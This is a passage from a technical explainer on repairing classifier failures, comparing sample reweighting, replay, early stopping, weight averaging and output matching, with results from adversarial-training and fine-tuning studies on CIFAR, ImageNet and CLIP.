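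The learned weights improved all three measures on both networks. The AutoAttack test used only 1,000 images, so the gain of 3.4 points on the large network amounts to a net 34 more images classified correctly. Holtz and colleagues also used held-out images to decide when to stop training, which can improve robust accuracy by itself.

Their results on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, make a better case for learned weights. There they used TRADES, a method that adds a penalty when a perturbation changes the model's probabilities. The weights applied only to this penalty:

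| Penalty | Clean | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 6 for every image | 56.5% | 26.9% |
| Strength 1 for every image | 62.4% | 22.2% |
| Strength 6 with learned weights | 62.8% | 27.2% |

Weakening the penalty for every image recovered 5.9 points of clean accuracy but lost 4.7 points of robust accuracy. The learned weights recovered slightly more clean accuracy without that loss, which suggests that choosing which images to penalize helped.

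Researchers still disagree about how to treat images near the decision boundary. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, describe some methods that emphasize these images and others that reduce their weights or perturbations. They selected training images that the model classified correctly but could misclassify after a perturbation a tenth of the usual size. Reducing the perturbations on these images hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the other images made the model much less robust. Wang and colleagues conclude that weights on boundary images also matter little for robustness, but they varied only the size of the perturbations, not the weights.

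### More weight on clean images

A simpler way to protect clean accuracy is to train on clean images more often. Hou and Liu (2026) tested this in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* with a network that receives the expected size of the perturbation along with the image. They trained it on clean images and on images with four sizes of perturbation, up to 8/255. Clean images had a sampling weight of *M* and each size of perturbation had a weight of 1, so the share of clean images was *M*/(*M* + 4). Raising *M* from 1 to 2 increases that share from 20% to 33%.

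They varied *M* alone, on two datasets and two networks:

| | Clean, *M* = 1 | Clean, *M* = 2 | Clean, *M* = 4 | Robust, *M* = 1 | Robust, *M* = 2 | Robust, *M* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.08% | 92.77% | 93.62% | 43.45% | 44.85% | 44.23% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 94.19% | 94.56% | 94.91% | 48.27% | 46.63% | 43.71% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 64.49% | 66.22% | 68.68% | 17.95% | 17.57% | 17.99% |
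| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 73.31% | 74.86% | 76.52% | 21.81% | 21.50% | 21.14% |

Robust accuracy here is measured at the largest perturbation. Doubling the weight on clean images raised clean accuracy in all four cases, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 1.4 points for ResNet-18 and fell by 1.6 points for WideResNet, the larger network. The rise could be ordinary variation between training runs, since it partly disappeared at *M* = 4. The fall is less likely to be, because WideResNet's robust accuracy dropped with every increase in *M* and was 45.36% at *M* = 3.

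The extra weight helped most where the model had lost the most clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 reached 75.42% clean accuracy when trained only on clean images, about 11 points higher than at *M* = 1. Raising *M* to 4 recovered 4.2 of those points with almost no change in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, WideResNet had lost only 1.2 points at *M* = 1, and the extra weight recovered 0.7 of them but lowered robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

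These figures assume that the network is given the size of the perturbation. When Hou and Liu gave a ResNet-18 trained with *M* = 3 the largest perturbation size for every image, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.85% to 87.44%. Its robust accuracy was 45.16% under PGD but 25.28% under AutoAttack, a more thorough attack, compared with 31.29% under AutoAttack for an ordinary network trained on the largest perturbation alone. Small differences in the table might therefore change under AutoAttack.

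### Less weight on hard examples

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, argue for giving difficult images less influence. They start with a linear model that has two labels. If an example lies on the correct side of the boundary at a distance *d*, its pull on the model during training is roughly proportional to:

1 − σ(*d*)

where σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)) is the probability of the correct label. A perturbation of size ε moves the example closer to the boundary and changes the pull to 1 − σ(*d* − ε).

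Adversarial training in effect already upweights hard examples. A hard example at a distance of 1 has a pull of 0.27, and an easy one at a distance of 4 has a pull of 0.02. Adversarial training with ε = 1 raises these to 0.50 and 0.05, which widens the gap from 0.25 to 0.45. Lee and colleagues prove that the gap widens whenever ε is less than the average of the two distances, assuming that all inputs have about the same length.

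Two further theorems describe what the model learns from hard examples. In this account, normal examples have one robust feature, which a perturbation can't reverse, and many weak features, which it can. Hard examples have weak features and, instead of a robust feature, a "memorization feature", which is as reliable as a robust feature during training but only as reliable as a weak one on new data.

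If the training data contain *m* normal and *n* hard examples, the model's weight on the robust feature is proportional to *m* and its weight on the memorization feature to *n*. It ignores the weak features. Lee and colleagues then prove that adding hard examples has these effects:

| Tested on | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New normal examples | Falls | Falls |
| New hard examples | Rises | Falls |

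Including hard examples raises clean accuracy on normal and hard examples together approximately when *n*³ ≤ β*m*³, where *n* and *m* are the numbers of hard and normal examples and β is the strength of a weak feature relative to the robust one. With β = 0.1, this holds until there are almost half as many hard examples as normal ones. Most datasets should meet this condition, so removing hard examples should usually improve robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy.

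The theorem about normal examples makes the questionable assumption that the model has a constant term *b* that favors one label. Hard examples hurt performance on normal examples by shrinking the weight on the robust feature, which makes *b* matter more. If *b* is zero, they have no effect on normal examples. The two labels are equally common and otherwise symmetric in this model, so there is no obvious reason for *b* to differ from zero.

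The predicted effect can also be tiny. If *b* is 0.5 and the robust feature is on average 2 standard deviations from zero, making a tenth of the training data hard lowers clean accuracy on normal examples from 96.35% to 96.33%.

The experiments better support the idea that a model learns little about robustness from hard examples. Lee and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often a model misclassified them during training. Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave a clean accuracy of 77.60%, nearly the same as the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the easiest images gave a robust accuracy of 39.56%, but on the hardest images it gave just 8.68%, which is below the 10% expected from random guessing.

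They then compared several ways of limiting the influence of hard images in adversarial training:

| Treatment of hard images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Hardest fifth removed | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| Lower weights for harder images | 86.10% | 53.20% |
| Softer labels for harder images | 87.13% | 54.03% |

Comparing no treatment with lower weights isolates the effect of weighting. The lower weights raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points and reduced clean accuracy by 1.1 points. With TRADES, they raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points and reduced clean accuracy by 1.0 point.

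Softer labels gave a better result. The target probability for the correct label ranged from 100% for the easiest image to 50% for the hardest, with the rest spread over the other labels. Lee and colleagues suggest that a downweighted image still pushes the model toward a probability of 100%, while a softer label sets a lower target. That is consistent with the theory that weights make little difference once a model can fit every example exactly.

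Removing hard images was also less useful when the perturbations were smaller. With the hardest tenth removed, the results changed as follows:

| Largest perturbation | Change in clean accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | −0.75 points | +0.76 points |
| 4/255 | −0.54 points | +0.68 points |
| 2/255 | −1.22 points | −0.34 points |

At the smallest perturbation, removing the hardest examples hurt both measures. A failure slice consists of unperturbed natural inputs, so these experiments are weak evidence for discarding its hardest examples.

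Reweighting can also greatly reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues tried an earlier scheme that sets weights based on the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Its inventors had tested it in a faster form of adversarial training and in fine-tuning. In standard adversarial training, it cut clean accuracy from 86.75% to 25.91% and robust accuracy from 51.81% to 21.93%.

### When weighting helped

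Reweighting offset accuracy losses most convincingly when it targeted the examples responsible. The learned weights for TRADES did this image by image, and oversampling only the rarer failures restored much of the agreement that the safety judge from aipsy-judge had lost. Extra weight on clean images also helped where adversarial training had greatly reduced clean accuracy.

In the other experiments, weighting mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Logistic regression missed fewer near-misses but raised more false alarms, and on CIFAR-10, WideResNet gained a little clean accuracy but lost robust accuracy. This trade may still be worthwhile if one kind of error is much more harmful, but developers should first check whether changing the decision threshold would work as well.

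Weighting did little when the model already handled the failures, as XGBoost did, or when there were too few examples to learn from. The worst-group repair of the small language clusters probably had little effect because there were too few examples.

None of these experiments varies only the weight of newly added samples from a natural failure slice. Ferzana varied the weight of failures already in the training data. Hou and Liu studied artificial perturbations, as did Lee and colleagues. The experiments by He and colleagues repaired natural failures but used only one ratio on each task. A direct test would train on the same added samples at several weights, with the same number of steps and several random seeds, and measure accuracy on the slice, its control slices and ordinary data. Without such a test, the case for downweighting samples in a repair like the negation example rests mainly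 on theory and on results from other kinds of training.

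## Limiting how far retraining changes the model

A small sample weight slows the damage from a repair, but the full damage can still occur if training runs long enough. Developers can also limit how much the model changes by continuing to train on original data, stopping after a few small steps, averaging the old and new models, or penalizing the new model for departing from the old one's predictions.

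### Why fine-tuning causes forgetting

A network uses largely the same parameters for every input. When developers fine-tune it only on samples from a failure slice, each step changes those parameters to lower the loss on that slice. The loss doesn't include ordinary reviews, so training doesn't correct a step that makes their predictions worse. When a network gets worse at what it could do before, this is called forgetting.

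The distance that the parameters travel matters a lot. If *d* is their total change during fine-tuning, the average loss on ordinary reviews changes by approximately:

*g* · *d* + ½ *d*ᵀ*Hd*

Here *g* is the gradient of that loss at the old parameters, and *H* holds its second derivatives, which describe how fast the gradient changes. The old model was trained to minimize this loss, so *g* is close to zero and the second term dominates. That term grows with the square of the distance, so halving the distance cuts the damage to about a quarter. On the slice, where the old model does badly, the gradient is large and the loss at first falls in proportion to the distance. The first small steps therefore bring the most improvement relative to the harm they do. The approximation fails for large changes.

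### Replay

Replay puts the original data back into the loss:

1. Draw examples from the original training data, usually at random.
2. Mix them with the new samples in a fixed ratio, so that most batches contain both.
3. Fine-tune on the mixture and test it on held-out slice samples and ordinary data.
4. If ordinary accuracy falls too far, raise the share of originals and repeat.

Retraining on a mix of original and new data requires access to the original data, which developers who downloaded a finished model may not have. Mixing the two in equal parts also doubles the computation for each new sample.

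Published repairs give little guidance on the right share, because those by Ribeiro and Lundberg and by He and colleagues used different tasks and samples as well as different ratios.

In *Differences That Matter*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repaired a model that answers questions about images by generating one difficult sample for every original training example and training on both. They left other mixtures of old and new data to future work. Scores rose on all eight tasks compared with training on the originals alone, and accuracy on questions about diagrams went from 76.0% to 85.3%. But bad samples could still do harm despite the replay of old data. In a test with a lower-resolution version of the model, performance on diagrams fell further as more wholly generated images were added, probably because the image generator draws diagrams poorly.

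Hou and Liu's experiment with extra clean images in adversarial training comes closest to a controlled test of replay share. But their networks learned clean and perturbed images together from the start, so the experiment is better evidence about competing goals than about forgetting.

The new model still gets most randomly chosen originals right, and it learns little from training on them. The original dataset is often too large to include in every round of fine-tuning, so CoDev, Khani and Ribeiro's repair system, instead replays the originals on which the old and new models disagree most. Developers can store the old model's predictions once, but they have to run the new model over the originals after each round, which takes much less compute than training on all of them. Replaying only the originals whose predictions broke would overrepresent unusual cases, as adding only a model's mistakes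 does, so it seems sensible to keep some random originals too.

Another idea is to replay whatever the model forgets easily. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) studied a narrower kind of forgetting, in which a training image goes from correctly to incorrectly classified between one pass through the data and the next. They fine-tuned two small image classifiers on retinal scans and bird photographs and recorded which images were forgotten. Repeated runs of the same classifier tended to forget the same images, with rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.59. The two classifiers agreed less with each other, with a correlation of 0.30 on the retinal scans, so a list of easily forgotten images made for one model may not suit another.

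Training more often on the easily forgotten images made no reliable difference compared with uniform sampling in any of 48 comparisons. With three runs per setting, Daga and Ramu could detect only differences of at least about four accuracy points, so they may have missed a smaller benefit. Their images also all belonged to the task the model was learning, whereas replay protects data that a repair would otherwise leave out.

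Replay may protect only the kinds of input that it includes. *An efficient forgetting-aware fine-tuning framework for pretrained universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) reports this problem in models that predict the forces between atoms. Fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting of the original data, even with a lower learning rate or some layers frozen. Replay prevented this, but the parameters still changed a lot, and the model failed on certain materials outside its training data that it had described correctly before fine-tuning. The same could happen to a sentiment model that replays film reviews and later has to classify hotel reviews.

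### Small steps and early stopping

Early stopping requires only held-out samples from the slice and from ordinary inputs, not the original training data. Developers fine-tune at a low learning rate, test the model on both sets every few steps, and stop when accuracy on ordinary inputs falls by more than they will accept. They keep the best version saved before that point. This takes less computation than a full repair, not counting the repeated testing.

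A low learning rate alone doesn't limit how far retraining changes the model, because a model trained at half the rate for twice as many steps ends up with roughly the same weights. That may be why a lower rate didn't prevent forgetting in the models of atomic forces.

The best example of a short repair comes from Gao and colleagues, who found their failures with a system called AdaVision. It retrieves photographs that match a description, and a person marks the ones that the model gets wrong. They fine-tuned ViT-H/14, a large ImageNet classifier, on 600 of the retrieved photographs, without replay or weight averaging. To see how much the choice of photographs mattered, they also fine-tuned it on 600 found with plain captions such as "an image of a banana":

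| Accuracy on | Before | Plain captions | AdaVision photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 repaired groups | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The same groups, photographs from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 12 other difficult groups from the same classes | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| 19 control groups | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

More than half of the gain on the repaired groups came from training on any web photographs of the six classes involved. The targeted photographs added almost 9 points to that and did no visible harm to the control groups. (Another table in the paper puts the final control accuracy at 91.2%, which is still essentially unchanged.)

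Gao and colleagues used a low learning rate of 0.00001 and trained for only five steps of 16 images. If each step was a single update, a run used at most 80 of the 600 photographs. They chose these settings because early experiments showed only a slight drop in ImageNet accuracy. Their result shows that such limited fine-tuning can avoid forgetting, but a longer run on the same photographs might cause it.

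The retrained model could also make some new mistakes without changing its overall ImageNet score. On the six repaired classes, ImageNet accuracy rose from 87.7% to 92.9%. With 50 validation images per class, that is about 16 more correct predictions out of 50,000, and an equal number of new errors in other classes would cancel them. The control groups cover the most likely places for such errors, but counting the images that went from correct to incorrect after retraining would show whether there were any.

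Xu and colleagues didn't test their warning that this kind of fine-tuning can reduce accuracy elsewhere. The four methods they compared with their own all generate new images rather than fine-tune on retrieved photographs. They also trained their classifiers from scratch, so forgetting couldn't occur.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Developers can also fine-tune freely and undo part of the change afterward. If θ_old and θ_new are the parameters before and after fine-tuning, the averaged model is:

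θ(α) = (1 − α) × θ_old + α × θ_new

At α = 0 this is the old model, and at α = 1 it is the fully repaired one. By the approximation above, an average with α = 0.25 has moved a quarter as far and does about a sixteenth of the damage. The procedure is:

1. Save the old model and fine-tune a copy of it on the new samples.
2. Compute θ(α) for a range of values, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
3. Test each averaged model on a validation set from the slice and another from ordinary data.
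4. Choose the value with the best trade-off and test that model once on fresh data.

Averaging the parameters of the old and new models takes one fine-tuning run and about ten rounds of testing, and it requires no original training data apart from the validation set. The averaged model is also no slower to use than the old one, unlike a system that runs both models and averages their predictions. But the new model must have been fine-tuned from the old one. Two networks trained separately from scratch usually store what they have learned in different parameters, so averaging them gives a poor model.

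The choice of α depends on how developers combine the two validation scores. Suppose that a repair has these effects on a sentiment model, with the slice making up 2% of reviews:

| α | Change on the slice | Change elsewhere | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +12 points | −0.03 points | +0.21 points |
| 0.50 | +17 points | −0.10 points | +0.24 points |
| 0.75 | +19 points | −0.23 points | +0.15 points |
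| 1.00 | +20 points | −0.41 points | 0.00 points |

α = 1 has the highest simple average of the two scores but gains nothing overall. When the scores are weighted by how often each kind of review occurs, α = 0.5 is best. The difference between 0.21 and 0.24 points is far too small to measure with a typical validation set, so developers could reasonably pick the smaller α to break fewer predictions.

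Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues developed this procedure, which they called PAINT, in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022). They applied it to CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with written labels and can therefore handle classes it was never specifically trained on. On nine tasks where CLIP did poorly, they raised accuracy by 15 to 60 percentage points and kept ImageNet accuracy within one point of the original. In their online demonstration on handwritten digits, an α of about 0.25 raises CLIP's accuracy on digits by around 50 points with a negligible loss on CIFAR-10.

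Handwritten digits and everyday photographs have little in common, so a model can learn one without much conflict with the other. A failure slice is harder to separate from the rest of the data. For example, reviews with indirect negation share most of their words and all of their labels with ordinary reviews, so the best trade-off between fixing the failures and keeping general accuracy may be much less favorable.

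Later work has found both gains and losses with averaging. *On the Effectiveness of Adaptation Strategies for VLM-Based Federated Learning* (2026) used it on a CLIP model of similar size, fine-tuned to classify satellite images. Giving more weight to the fine-tuned model improved results on satellite images and lowered them on ImageNet. But after enough fine-tuning, a small amount of mixing improved both.

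*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) applied averaging to classifiers that identify animals at a fixed site as conditions change. It reports that averaging, recalibration and switching between saved models could recover some of the accuracy lost over time. The switching test used future labels to pick the best model, so it shows only what a perfect choice would achieve. In this paper α multiplies the old weights, so 0.25 here corresponds to 0.75 in PAINT.

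### Matching the old model's predictions

Two models can have very different parameters and still give nearly the same answers, so developers may prefer to limit changes in the answers directly. They do this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss on new samples + λ × average of [ Σᵧ *f*_old(*y*|*x*) × log( *f*_old(*y*|*x*) / *f*_new(*y*|*x*) ) ]

The average runs over ordinary inputs *x*, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes change. Developers run the old model once on a large collection of ordinary inputs and store its probabilities. They then train on both the new samples and the stored probabilities, and choose λ on the same two kinds of validation set as before. The inputs don't need labels, so a company can use reviews from its own logs. The main drawback is the extra training on those reviews.

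This penalty helps preserve the old model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose the old model correctly gives a review a 0.94 probability of being positive. The penalty is 0.18 if the repair lowers this to 0.70, and 0.06 if the repair raises it to 0.99. With replay on the true label, the loss would fall as the probability rose to 0.99, even if 0.94 was better calibrated.

Matching the old model's predictions also preserves its mistakes. If the logs contain "I didn't think the eggs were very good", the penalty pushes the new model back toward calling it positive, which works against the repair. Developers can avoid this by removing inputs from the failure slice before storing the old model's predictions, or by labeling those inputs correctly.

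Robust self-training, which Raghunathan and colleagues studied as a remedy for the cost of adversarial training, uses the same idea. It has two steps:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way and use it to label a large collection of unlabeled inputs.
2. Train a new model on the original data and these inputs, both as they are and with perturbations.

Training on the unperturbed inputs keeps the new model's predictions close to the old one's, and training on the perturbed inputs makes its predictions less likely to change when an input changes slightly. The new model can start from scratch, so the method can reduce interference even when forgetting isn't the cause.

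For linear models without noise, they prove that this never increases the error on ordinary inputs. They assume unlimited unlabeled inputs, enough to know the covariance matrix Σ exactly. Among all the weights that fit the labeled data and ignore the perturbations, the method picks those that minimize:

(θ − θ_old)ᵀΣ(θ − θ_old)

This is the average squared difference between the new and old predictions on ordinary inputs. The true weights also satisfy both requirements, so the method moves from the old model to the nearest point of a flat set that contains the truth. By Pythagoras' theorem:

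old error = new error + average squared difference between old and new predictions

The new error therefore can't exceed the old one. The error under perturbations equals the new error on ordinary inputs, because perturbations no longer change the predictions.

The same geometry applies to the earlier example in which a correct sample misled a linear model whose true weights were (1, 0). Averaging and output matching give very different repairs:

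| Repair | Weights | Output for the added sample | Error on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary training | (0.50, 0.50) | 1 | 2.25 |
| Best average of the two models above | (0.11, 0.11) | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Fit the sample and match old outputs | (0.89, 0.11) | 1 | 0.11 |

Early stopping follows the same straight line as averaging, so it does no better than 0.89. Penalizing the distance between the old and new weights, while still fitting the sample, would give (0.50, 0.50) again. Output matching works better here because the second feature varies more in the unlabeled inputs, so the method penalizes changes to that feature's weight more heavily.

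Real networks don't satisfy these assumptions, but the method still recovered much of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. Raghunathan and colleagues combined it with two forms of adversarial training:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial (PG-AT) | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PG-AT with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Adversarial (TRADES) | 84.0% | 55.4% |
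| TRADES with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points of clean accuracy lost with PG-AT and 5.7 of the 11.2 lost with TRADES, and it made both models more robust. With smaller perturbations, PG-AT with robust self-training had better clean accuracy than ordinary training at every training set size tested.

These runs used 500,000 unlabeled images, ten times the number of labeled ones, so the extra data could explain some of the gain. Ordinary self-training on the same images, without perturbations, raised clean accuracy from 95.2% to 96.4%. But a method that used the images only to teach the model to ignore perturbations, without matching the old model's predictions, reached 83.2% clean accuracy, slightly below plain TRADES. This is the best evidence that matching the old predictions contributed to the gain.

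Robust self-training also helped when there was no lost accuracy to recover, as with rotated and shifted images. Depending on how the researchers chose the rotations, it raised clean accuracy from 95.0% or 95.1% to 95.8%, and accuracy on rotated images by 1.2 or 3.2 points.

### The effect of model size

Gao and colleagues suspect that smaller models forget more, and suggest weight averaging or replay for them. They tested a smaller model, a ResNet-50, which failed on 57% of images in their difficult groups, compared with 28% for ViT-H/14. But they repaired only ViT-H/14, so their experiment can't show whether its size protected it from forgetting.

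Ilharco and colleagues found that PAINT worked better on larger versions of CLIP, plausibly because a larger model can learn the new task with less change to what it already does. Their evidence is from 2022 and concerns whole new tasks, so it supports the warning only indirectly.

Large models can still forget if training goes far enough. The satellite-image model was about as large as one that Ilharco and colleagues had patched with PAINT, but its developers trained it for longer and updated all its parameters, not only those in the part that processes images. Updating all the parameters caused a substantial loss of accuracy on natural photographs. Developers who borrow settings from a published repair should therefore match its model size, training length and set of updated parameters, and still measure forgetting in their own model.
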